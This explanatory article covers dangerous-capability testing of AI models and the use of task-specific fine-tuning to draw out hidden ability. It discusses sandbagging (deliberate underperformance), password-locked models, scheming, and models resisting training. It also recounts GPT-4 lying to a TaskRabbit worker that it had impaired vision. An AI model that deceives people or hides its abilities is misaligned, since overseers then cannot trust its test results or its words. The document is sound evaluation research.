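# Fine-tuning models on dangerous tasks before testing what they can do

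## Dangerous capability tests and why they can understate a model

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that would let it, or a person using it, cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network without human guidance. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent groups run them too. Testers usually give the finished model a task and count how often it succeeds. They can also train the model further beforehand on tasks related to the danger under test, which is called task-specific fine-tuning. The reason for doing this is that a model can score low on the ordinary test even when it has the ability.

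Large developers have published safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities they would find intolerable without safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among those companies, dangerous capability tests establish whether a model has any of these capabilities. A score that is too high leads a developer to add protections the model did not need, while a score that is too low puts a dangerous model into use without them. If the developer has also published that model's weights (the numbers that training produced, which are all anyone needs to run it), nobody can recall it.

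### Testing the pieces and testing the whole

Testers can test a model on part of a harmful task or on the whole task. A component task is a short task that tests one step or skill. In an end-to-end run, the model attempts the entire task in simulation. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes bottleneck assessments, which test for a skill that experts believe attackers lack and need in order to succeed, from threat simulations, which simulate a large part of the scenario. Threat simulations take more work to build and run, but they don't depend on experts having picked the right skill, as bottleneck assessments do.

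A simulated attack on a corporate network shows how much the two can differ. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a 32-step attack called The Last Ones, which runs from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gave an earlier estimate of 14 hours. AISI also keeps a set of capture-the-flag challenges, which test specific skills in isolation. In each one, the solver must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden string of text.

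AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73 percent of its attempts at the expert-level challenges. On the 32-step range, it finished 3 runs out of 10 and completed 22 steps on average, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps. No earlier model had finished the range. The trade outlet TechInformed has since reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed one run in ten. Moonshot later released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain.

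A finished run is also limited evidence, because the range has no active defenders, the model faces no penalty for tripping an alarm, and the testers give it initial access to the network. AISI therefore drew no conclusion about well-defended systems.

### What a low score can mean

A model that fails the range at step 9 may not know how to do that step, but it may also have failed for other reasons. It may have refused, since developers train released models to decline requests that look harmful, such as an instruction to attack a network. It may have written its commands in a format that the test software could not read. It may also have behaved like a chat assistant, because a model trained mostly to answer one message at a time may stop halfway and suggest that the user do the rest, or wait for an approval that nobody is there to give. METR, an American non-profit that tests models for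 autonomy, counts refusals, format errors and chat habits, along with bugs in the test, as failures that a little training or repair would remove. Developers can address refusals directly by testing a helpful-only model, a version with little or no training to refuse harmful requests. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test, is harder to deal with because it can look exactly like inability.

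Failure early in a run also hides how a model would do on later steps. Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, centres on the computers that control physical plant. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections and did not finish, so the runs gave almost no information about how it would do on the industrial part, and AISI warned against concluding that it was weak there. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a newer checkpoint of the model (a later saved version) had finished both ranges. The newer checkpoint may simply have been better, but anyone who had concluded from the first result that the model was weak at industrial attacks would have had to withdraw that conclusion within months.

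Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measured and the performance that more effort would have reached. A single test can't show the size of the gap, because measuring it requires that extra effort. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, concludes that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

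### Why long runs suffer most

Small faults can greatly lower a model's score on a long task. If a model must pass all $n$ steps to finish a run, and passes each independently with probability $p$, its chance of finishing is $p^n$. With 32 steps, the model finishes 19 percent of its runs when $p = 0.95$ and 72 percent when $p = 0.99$. On a component task that tests a single step, the same improvement raises the score by only four percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from noise in a few dozen attempts. So if a formatting slip or an occasional refusal caused the model to lose those four points, an easy fix would barely change the component scores but would nearly quadruple the end-to-end score. Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 96 percent per step under the same 32-step formula.

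Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. An agent that sees a command fail can try again, so many errors only slow it down. One very hard step can also stop every run at the same place, and then making the other steps more reliable doesn't increase the number of finished runs. The formula fits errors from which a run does not recover, such as a refusal halfway through or a summary of earlier work that omits a detail the agent needs twenty steps later.

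An older result shows that a score of zero can hide partial success. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model scored 0 percent over 100 trials on autonomous replication tasks, yet in most attempts it completed individual substeps, such as creating login keys or getting into a remote machine. A few attempts made real progress and passed the automatic grader. When staff read the transcripts, they found failures the grader had missed. In one, the model had built a web server with the right interface, but the server never drew its answers from a language model, which was the point of the task. The zero was therefore correct, but readers cannot tell from it whether GPT-4o missed by a wide margin or needed only a few fixes to succeed.

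### The means of elicitation

Prompting takes the least effort. Evaluators reword the instructions, add a worked example or explain what the tools do. The next step is to improve the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns so it can act as an agent. A poor scaffold can hide a model's ability. When METR (2024) ran versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, two agents adapted from public projects did noticeably worse than METR's own very simple agent running the same model. It was harder to do much better than the simple agent. METR reworked the prompts, added tools, and trained a second model on nearly 9,000 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. GPT-4's success rate rose from 30 to 38 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

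Evaluators can also spend more computation at test time, by letting the model work longer or submit more answers. This is usually measured in tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads or writes. On AISI's ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and AISI points out that this takes no particular skill from the operator. The gain varies widely by task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of about 12 points when they went from the customary 64,000 tokens to 5 million. The gain was about 15 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and about 8 when it wasn't. On a software engineering benchmark, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. The cyber results matter more for dangerous capabilities, and there all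 ten models on the capture-the-flag set were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores show only the minimum they can do.

Training takes the most effort, and unlike everything above, it changes the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. Either can be used for task-specific fine-tuning. METR's study gives some idea of how much training can matter in general. GPT-4 solved 5 percent of the tasks after its initial training on text, before OpenAI had taught it to follow instructions. The June 2023 version solved 30 percent with the same basic scaffold. That gain is three times what METR's own improvements added afterwards. METR had spent only a day or two on prompting the earlier version, so the true gap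 was probably smaller. OpenAI's training also wasn't aimed at METR's tasks, let alone at dangerous ones, so the result is little guide to what task-specific fine-tuning would have added on top. METR tentatively concluded that large further gains are not easy once a developer has competently trained a model for agency, though it also expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

Evaluators who train a model may train and adjust it on development tasks, but they have to score it on separate, held-out test tasks. To judge whether they have put in enough effort, METR's example protocol for autonomy tests uses the question of whether another team could "rapidly and predictably improve" the score on the test tasks. If so, the score is not yet an upper bound, which is a level of capability that the evaluators expect no actor in the stated threat model to exceed. (A threat model is an account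 of who might cause the harm and with what means.) Evaluators can add a safety margin to the measured score to account for gains they did not achieve themselves.

### The GPT-4 tests of 2023

Doubts about testing models without first fine-tuning them on the dangerous task date back to the first such tests. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to ARC Evals, a small Alignment Research Center team that later became METR. The team wanted to know whether the model could replicate autonomously, which they defined as surviving on a cloud server, obtaining money and computing power, and using them to make more copies of itself.

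The elicitation was light by later standards. The testers put the model in a simple loop where it could run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself, and gave it a little money and an account with a language model service. They reviewed each action the model proposed, carrying out the safe ones and simulating the results of any that could have done harm. For example, an email to a target went to a researcher, who answered in the target's place. When the model got stuck, they made small changes to the prompt.

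OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that preliminary assessments, "conducted with no task-specific finetuning", found the model ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The model did better on some parts of these tasks. For example, it got a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA for it, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have impaired vision.

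OpenAI was unusually plain about the limits of the negative result. ARC had not been able to fine-tune the model and had not had access to the final version, which had a longer context and better problem-solving, both relevant to what had held the earlier versions back. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* adds that "fine-tuning for task-specific behavior could lead to a difference in performance". It says that nobody could judge the released model reliably without a test of the final version and fine-tuning by ARC itself. ARC Evals wrote on its site that its evaluations "aren't yet robust", and gave the lack of fine-tuning as an important reason.

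ARC's finding was about GPT-4 in early 2023 and doesn't show what models can do now. Later tests mostly studied the skills needed for replication separately. RepliBench, a 2025 test suite, split replication into 20 families of component tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of them when one success in ten tries counted as passing a task. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), whose title claims the ability that ARC had failed to find, reports that nobody had run those skills as a single pipeline.

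ARC's missing experiment is still disputed. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, compares prompting a helpful-only model with fine-tuning it for the capability being tested. Its author did not think the models of the time were capable of targeted sandbagging, and held that a developer who can justify that claim probably doesn't need capability-specific fine-tuning. This argument addresses models that hide what they can do, but not people who steal the weights or download an open-weight model, since they can do the fine-tuning themselves. The post treats that risk separately, asking whether the testers are more capable than the attackers they stand in for.

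Fine-tuning a model before testing it makes the result harder to interpret, because it changes the model being tested. If a model fails the 32-step range as released, then finishes it after a month of training on related tasks, it would be unclear whether the training brought out an ability the released model already had or added a new one. It would also be unclear whether a real attacker would have got as far.

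## What task-specific fine-tuning is and how it is done

People use "fine-tuning" for at least five things that evaluators may do to a model before testing it for dangerous capabilities. Two are task-specific, two are more general preparation, and one makes the test worthless. Suppose, for example, that a team wants to know whether a model can complete AISI's 32-step network attack.

### Five kinds of training

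The team might start by removing refusals, which means training the model to comply with requests it would otherwise decline, so that it will attempt the attack. This takes little data. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites four studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning undid a model's safety training. Removing refusals is not in itself task-specific, because the model doesn't practise any skill the attack needs. But if the training examples are good answers, they can also teach the skill. For example, a model trained on a thousand correct solutions to hacking exercises also learns about hacking, so the training is task-specific even if the team only meant to stop the refusals.

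General training in instruction following and tool use prepares the model to work as an agent by teaching it to write commands in the right format, read the output and carry on until the task is finished. Developers do much of this for their products anyway. It is not task-specific, though it can raise a hacking score a lot. Training on software repair is a borderline case, since finding a bug and finding a security hole take similar skills. It can reasonably be counted as task-specific if the team picked the repairs for their security flaws, and as general training if the collection is broad.

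Training on related agentic tasks counts as task-specific fine-tuning. The model practises multi-step tasks that need the same skills as the test, such as capture-the-flag challenges or small practice networks. Training aimed at one threat also counts, but is narrower. The team starts from a particular threat model, such as one person stealing data from a company, and builds tasks around the steps where it expects the model to fail. One example is OpenAI's "malicious fine-tuning", which trains a model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous domain to estimate the worst case. A mixed set of hacking challenges made up mostly of corporate-network tasks could count as either kind. The score is valid in both cases, but if the model has improved only on corporate networks, the team has learned little about how it would do on industrial ones.

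Training on the test tasks makes the score invalid. A model that has practised on the 32-step range may have memorised the route through it, and would finish the range without being able to attack any other network. A copy of the range with new machine names and passwords is harder to classify, because the team could describe it as a related task. If the same sequence of moves solves both, the copy is still the test task and the team should keep it out of the training data.

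### METR's procedure

METR set out a procedure in 2024 in its elicitation guidelines and its example protocol for autonomy tests. At a minimum, it asks for basic fine-tuning in instruction following, tool use and general agency. It also asks for a scaffold that lets the model reason step by step, use a command line, and manage tasks too long for its context (the amount of text it can take in at once). The model should not be noticeably worse at these basics than earlier generations of models, and evaluators who have several versions of the model should test the strongest.

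This minimum does not include task-specific fine-tuning. The GPT-4 experiment supports the minimum, since most of the improvement came from OpenAI's general training. It provides little evidence about training beyond the minimum, because METR could use only supervised fine-tuning through OpenAI's interface and did not use human demonstrations to train the model that chose the actions. In the procedure, task-specific training comes later, as one way to fix failures that remain after the basics are in place.

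**Choosing the tasks.** METR suggests using the public part of its task suite for development and the unpublished part for the test. A team that trains the model will probably need a separate set for training, because it can't use tasks the model has trained on to check whether the training carries over to new ones. METR would also like each set to differ from the next about as much as the test differs from the real world, but lists this as a future improvement. For the network attack, this would be a reason to hold out whole networks rather than just a few steps of a network the model has already seen.

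**Training and inspecting failures.** The team runs the model on the development tasks, reads the transcripts and sorts the failures into three kinds by what training could do about them. Spurious failures are the refusals, malformed commands and other easily repaired faults described earlier. According to METR, an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct these mistakes, and they keep recurring in the same form. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical point. Task-specific fine-tuning is mostly an attempt to reduce these real failures. Tradeoffs are habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but training it to check less may cause more mistakes elsewhere. The team works on the most important failures, by training the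 model or improving the scaffold, and then runs the development tasks again.

The team may stop once it has fixed or patched every spurious failure and dealt with all the major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, it may also stop after dealing with the five most important causes. The number five is somewhat arbitrary. New failures after five repairs could mean that the model is near its limit or that a sixth repair would help as much as the fifth. The rule also depends on weaknesses showing up as recognisable failures, and METR concedes that some technique might improve a model's reasoning overall without any pattern of failures pointing to it. Google DeepMind has no firmer rule. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), it ties the effort to what a motivated bad actor would put in, and calls the appropriate amount an open question.

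To score the fine-tuned model, evaluators run it on the held-out tasks and read every run that fell short of full marks. If the cause was spurious, or of a kind they had already decided to patch, they may fix it and rerun the task, patch it and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. They leave all other failures in the score. METR allows these corrections so that evaluators can estimate what moderate further effort would achieve without doing all of that work. On a long attack, the corrections can go too far, because if evaluators rescue a run at step 9 and the model then finishes, they have not seen it complete the attack alone.

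Identical runs can also give very different results, so evaluators who want to show that a model is below some level of concern should repeat the tasks until the 95 percent confidence interval lies below that level. METR asks them to correct for deciding when to stop based on the results, and to treat the model as above the level if the interval does not lie below it.

**Checking for overfitting and memorisation.** A model that does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks has probably overfitted, especially if it fails in different ways on the two sets. METR suggests also scoring a version with less fine-tuning, because overfitting can hide an ability by lowering test performance. Memorisation makes a model look more able than it is. Signs of it include quoting an existing solution at length word for word, or a high score from an agent whose reasoning shows little understanding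 of the task. Evaluators drop tasks that the model has memorised and reweight the rest. They need specific evidence of memorisation, beyond a surprisingly high score, because a developer who wanted a low result could otherwise explain away the successes.

METR had not carried out a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines. It had not confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure are distinct or that they respond to training as expected, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It suggested, but did not require, testing whether the whole procedure finds an ability deliberately hidden in a model.

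METR published the guidelines as version 0.1 and hoped to improve them in numbered versions, but it does not appear to have revised them since. The list of updates on METR's site, which runs to November 2026, includes no new version, though this is weak evidence because the list omits the original guidelines too. The list does include METR's September 2024 suggestion that the US AI Safety Institute expand the advice on elicitation in the institute's own draft.

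### Learning from demonstrations

METR leaves the choice of training method to the evaluators. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect demonstrations and adjust the model's parameters, written $\theta$, to make those demonstrations more probable:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is a task, $y$ is a demonstration of how to do it, and $y_t$ is the demonstration's $t$-th token. $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to that token given the task and the preceding tokens. For an agent, a demonstration is the record of a whole attempt, and the sum normally covers what the agent wrote but not what its tools returned. The formula does not account for success, so the model also learns to imitate the mistakes in a demonstration.

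Greenblatt and colleagues tested how much fine-tuning data it takes to bring out an ability a model already has. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the models without the password to try to recover the hidden performance. A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it on tasks that required long answers, such as coding and mathematics. A multiple-choice test required a few hundred demonstrations.

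The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, often left performance far below what the password unlocked, no matter how many answers were used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, for which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If the earlier model was much less capable, the training could have left some of the newer model's ability hidden.

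Good demonstrations are harder to get for long tasks. An expert needs about 20 hours for each run of the 32-step attack, so a hundred demonstrations would take about 2,000 hours. The team could save time by recording component tasks instead, but those recordings wouldn't show how the steps fit together. Expert demonstrations also seldom include the errors a model tends to make, so the model gets little practice at recovering from them. A model might also be better at the task than any available person, in which case nobody could write a demonstration that shows its full ability.

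### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a program or a person to score the model's attempts. Training raises the expected reward:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

In the simplest case, the reward $R$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The reward has to be reliable because training reinforces whatever earns it. For instance, if OpenAI had trained GPT-4o with the automatic grader that passed the model's faulty web server, the model would have learned to build more servers like it.

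The model also has to succeed sometimes. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of $N$ attempts at the same task, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If only one of 64 attempts succeeds, its $A_i$ is 63/64 and each of the others has an $A_i$ of −1/64. If all 64 fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

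A model that completes a long attack once in 1,000 attempts has a $1 - 0.999^{64}$, or about 6 percent, chance of succeeding at least once in a group of 64, so about fifteen groups in sixteen are wasted. The model may still be fairly good at the individual steps. If the attack has 32 independent steps, as in the formula from the previous section, the model passes each one about 81 percent of the time. At 87 percent per step, it would complete about one attempt in 100, and 47 percent of the groups would contain a success. A modest improvement in the steps, from any source, can therefore determine whether reinforcement learning on the whole attack works.

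The same thing happens in real training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs. In nearly every group of attempts, all of them failed. Training was stable, but by the end only about 5 percent of attempts passed any test, and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs. Each attempt involved about ten commands, and a single score at the end could not show which of them had mattered. This problem would be worse for a network attack, which has many more steps.

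One remedy is to begin with demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues tried to restore hidden performance using only a score, they recovered most of it in coding but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model started out too weak to come across good solutions. Adding supervised fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations often produced high accuracy in fewer steps. The demonstrations only have to bring the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds, so they don't have to show its full ability.

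Another remedy is to add easier tasks, which is closer to what evaluators do when they train on component tasks before an end-to-end run. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model never succeeded at first, and four reinforcement learning methods failed to change that, including three meant to help when rewards are scarce. When they mixed in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large graphs without any change to the training method. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65 percent of the large ones.

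The choice of easier tasks made a large difference. When the mixture included two-branch graphs, the model often learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, and when it included branches only two nodes long, the model learned to look the answer up directly. Neither habit helped on the large graphs. Evaluators who train on component tasks may face the same problem, since a model can become very good at isolated hacking challenges without having to plan a route through a network. The small graphs that worked needed the same kind of search as the large ones, and it may be hard to build a small network attack that resembles the full one so closely. Evaluators could also give partial reward for each step completed, though a model might then perfect the early steps and never learn the late ones.

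It is less clear how many successes training needs. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a puzzle game where a model has to learn to switch tools after the usual one fails. A training run had an even chance of learning to switch when the expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switched and won was about 35. If the same number applied to the model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, it would need about 560 groups, or 36,000 attempts at the whole attack. This is only a rough estimate, because the models studied had at most 85 million parameters and the threshold changed with the learning rate, optimizer and model size.

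Fine-tuning can reuse the same tasks. In one setting, all 10 runs learned to switch when the model saw 400 problems eight times each, compared with only 1 in 10 when it saw each problem once. That would help evaluators who have only a few realistic ranges, though it may not hold for harder tasks. *What Broke & Why* lists its small set of about 280 bugs, which the model saw repeatedly, as one reason its training failed.

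A training run that brings no improvement is weak evidence that the model can't learn the task. In 138 of 210 runs in the puzzle game, the model didn't learn to switch away from its usual tool for any of the nine rules tested, while in 53 it learned to switch for all nine. Two runs with the same settings could produce these opposite results. When switching was rare enough in the model's original training data, the model learned it in none of 90 runs. Those runs made the model less likely to switch than before, because they kept rewarding the usual tool, which worked most of the time. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then repeated one of these settings with four and eight times as much training, and the model learned to switch in 15 of 20 runs.

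## When a fine-tuned score bounds what attackers could reach

Suppose evaluators train a model on related tasks, run it on AISI's 32-step range, and it still never finishes. They have learned that their own effort did not get the model through. What they want to know is whether an attacker's effort would. No score can settle that alone, because any score, with or without fine-tuning, is only a lower bound on capability. To treat it as an upper bound, the evaluators have to name an actor and defend four premises:

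1. The actor could train the model.
2. The evaluators' data, skill and computing power at least match the actor's.
3. Training on related tasks carries over to the full run.
4. Techniques that appear later will not overtake the result.

If all four premises are true, the actor should do no better than the fine-tuned model, so the score bounds the risk from that actor. The test run doesn't check any of the premises, which are claims about people, tasks and the future.

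Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether elicitation is as good as it could be. They make an exception, in principle, for the misuse of existing models. In that case, evaluators only have to find what people could draw out of the model, which may be much less than its full potential, and they can do this if they are better at elicitation than the attackers. The four premises state what that exception requires. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 did not meet the requirement.

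The exception applies only to human attackers, not to a model acting on its own. Redwood Research distinguishes elicitation that bounds what a human adversary could do with a model from elicitation that bounds what the model itself might do once deployed. Even if the testers are shown to be more skilled than the attackers, a model pursuing its own ends might use abilities that no person had managed to bring out.

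### Whether the attacker can train the model

A score from prompting alone does not bound what someone with the weights could reach. For someone who can only send prompts, the fine-tuned score is probably still a bound, but a loose one. Che, Casper and colleagues give some support for this in *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities*. They took models from which developers' techniques had removed harmful capabilities, and tried to restore them with five kinds of attack through the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or internal activations. The success of the attacks on the model's internals gave conservative estimates of how well unseen prompt attacks would do. However, the study concerned suppressed capabilities, and the result may not hold for long agentic tasks.

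A loose bound may lead the developer to build safeguards against an ability that no customer could reach. The fine-tuned version may also be weaker in some respects, because training can push a model towards a method that suits it badly. It is therefore safer to use the highest score that any version of the model achieved.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can have advantages that outsiders lack, such as helpful-only models and permission to fine-tune. Evaluators lose most of these advantages over attackers if the weights leak or the developer publishes them, which is also when a fine-tuned test matters most. A developer who relies on these advantages therefore has to show that nobody can steal the weights, and Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believed in 2024 that a determined state could steal them.

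### Whether the evaluators match the attacker

For weak actors this comparison can be fairly easy. A Redwood Research post describes a hypothetical red team (people who play the attacker in a test) of 100 full-time contractors. The team would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists, and its members would probably be more skilled. But it could not stand in for the entire machine learning research community, and according to the post, a developer could probably never build a test adversary that does.

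States are harder to judge because information about what they can do is classified, and they have expertise that a test team may lack. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that the worry about states may be less pressing while models don't greatly exceed human ability, because a capable state could carry out its plans directly, without eliciting anything from a model. That would change if a model offered something new or made attacks much cheaper. Even a model below human level could make attacks much cheaper by automating them at scale.

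A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes one kind, the inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe even with every restriction removed. One of its premises is that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with malicious users, so the developer must identify those users, estimate their resources and judge how motivated they are. Developers' frameworks can be vague on these points. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 75 percent for tying its elicitation effort to the resources available to threat actors. It withheld the rest partly because the framework did not specify those resources or how much computation would go into fine-tuning.

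Comparing headcount and budgets can miss what matters most in training, which is whether the data suits the model. Clymer and colleagues list several ways supervised fine-tuning can fail to bring out an ability. The model might do the task best using a method that the demonstrations don't show, the optimisation might fail, or the data might be too scarce or too uniform.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations can lower a model's score if they teach a weaker method than the one it would otherwise use. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that might solve hard physics problems either by deriving an exact answer or by writing a simulation. (Scheming here means a model covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.) Training the model only on derivations makes it less likely to simulate, which lowers its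 score if simulation was its stronger method. Redwood Research notes that agents on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training those agents to work like the experts might well have made them perform worse.

How much these failures weaken the bound depends on whether the attacker would suffer them too. If the optimisation fails for anybody using current methods, the bound holds. But the bound is wrong if the evaluators had 50 demonstrations and the attacker has 5,000, or if the attacker notices that the model does better by simulation. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can write demonstrations of a kind of security hole that no human has found. This matters less than it seems for misuse, as long as attackers can't write them either, but it matters a great deal for a model acting alone.

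Reinforcement learning partly solves this problem, since it needs only a way to check success. A forum post, *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis*, optimistically proposes that, with rare exceptions, existing training techniques can get a model to do a task it is capable of, provided that people can check whether it has done the task and the model is not wildly superhuman. In the post's example, only a successful hacker could make a blue banana appear on a certain computer, so people can reward the model for making it appear without knowing how to hack the computer themselves. Network attacks suit this approach well, because the model either controls the target at the end or it doesn't. Tasks whose results take a laboratory to verify are less suitable.

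The hypothesis is about what training can usually do, but a particular training run can still fail. As the previous section showed, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds by chance. Clymer and colleagues therefore treat failed reinforcement learning as weaker evidence of inability than failed supervised fine-tuning, so an evaluator who wants a bound has reason to try both.

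A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training deliberately. Redwood Research reports that this is Evan Hubinger's main worry about supervised fine-tuning, but the Redwood author worries more about the ordinary failures above.

### Whether practice carries over to the full run

Apply the earlier formula for independent steps to a task of 20 steps. Before training, the model passes each step 90 percent of the time. After training on component tasks, it passes each 97 percent of the time. Its chance of finishing goes from

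$$0.90^{20} \approx 0.12 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

Now suppose that one of the 20 steps is much harder, that the model passes it only 5 percent of the time, and that the training doesn't help with it. The other 19 steps improve exactly as before:

$$0.05 \times 0.90^{19} \approx 0.007 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.05 \times 0.97^{19} \approx 0.028$$

In both cases, the training made finishing a little over four times as likely. In the first, it turned an unreliable attacker into one that succeeds more than half the time. In the second, the model's chance of finishing rose from 0.7 percent to 2.8 percent, and it could not have exceeded 5 percent even if the model had performed the other 19 steps perfectly.

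| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 steps improve from 0.90 to 0.97 | 12% | 54% |
| 19 steps improve, one stays at 0.05 | 0.7% | 2.8% |

An evaluator with component tasks for the 19 ordinary steps and none for the hard one would see the same excellent scores in both cases. From those scores alone, the evaluator would predict a finishing rate above 50 percent, but almost no full runs would succeed. An attacker who knew how to teach the model the hard step would gain more than the evaluator did from all the other training. Raising the success rate on that step from 5 to 50 percent raises the chance of finishing from 0.7 to 6.8 percent if the success rate on each other step is 90 percent, and from 2.8 to 28 percent if it is 97 percent. So matching an attacker's budget is not enough if the attacker has a specialist whom the evaluators lack.

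A small chance of finishing a task can still be dangerous. If an attacker can make 100 independent attempts, a 2.8 percent chance per attempt gives a 94 percent chance of at least one success, and even 0.7 percent gives about an even chance. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the single-attempt chance is the relevant one. The threat model has to state how many attempts the actor gets for the score to bound what they could reach.

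Carry-over from training to test is also harder to ensure for long tasks than for short ones. With multiple-choice questions, evaluators can split one pool at random, so that the training questions differ from the test questions only in content. Balesni and colleagues point out that this resemblance doesn't last when a model takes many steps, because its own earlier actions soon lead it to situations that the demonstrations never contained. They raise the problem for models that deliberately underperform, but an honest model faces the same change of conditions.

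The test itself may also be too narrow. A model that fails a cyber range with one intended route might still have found another way in, and real attackers can choose a target that suits their model. Balesni and colleagues ask that low scores on existing tests predict low scores on tests evaluators have not built, but they say it is often unclear whether one ability implies another.

### What the multiplication leaves out

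Multiplying step scores ignores an agent's ability to recover from errors. If an agent passes each step 90 percent of the time at the first try, and notices and repairs half of its failures, its success rate per step rises to 95 percent and its chance of finishing all 20 steps rises from 12 to 36 percent. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work from a command line, concludes that successful and failed runs differ in whether the agent recovers from an error, not in whether it makes one.

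Agents often miss the chance to correct an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several models work together. The original error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 percent of runs, but no response removed the fault. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover. But it suggests that an attacker might gain a lot by training an agent to recheck its beliefs, a habit that single-step component tasks would not teach.

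Steps can also share a cause of success or failure. Suppose a model passes 99 percent of the steps on the half of networks it finds easy and 81 percent on the half it finds hard. Its average is 90 percent, as in the example above, but it finishes about 42 percent of its 20-step runs, because it finishes 82 percent of those on the easy networks.

There is good evidence that something like this happens in practice. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models on individual software tasks and on chains of up to 20 linked ones, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a record. With two groups of chains excluded for suspect grading, multiplying the separate scores gave a predicted pass rate of 41.4 percent on the 20-task chains. The actual rate was 74.4 percent. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because a chain was graded only on its last task and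 on the earlier results that later tasks depended on. Wan and colleagues say the rest arises because a model that handles the early tasks in a given setting tends to handle the later ones too. They don't say how much of the 33-point gap each cause explains.

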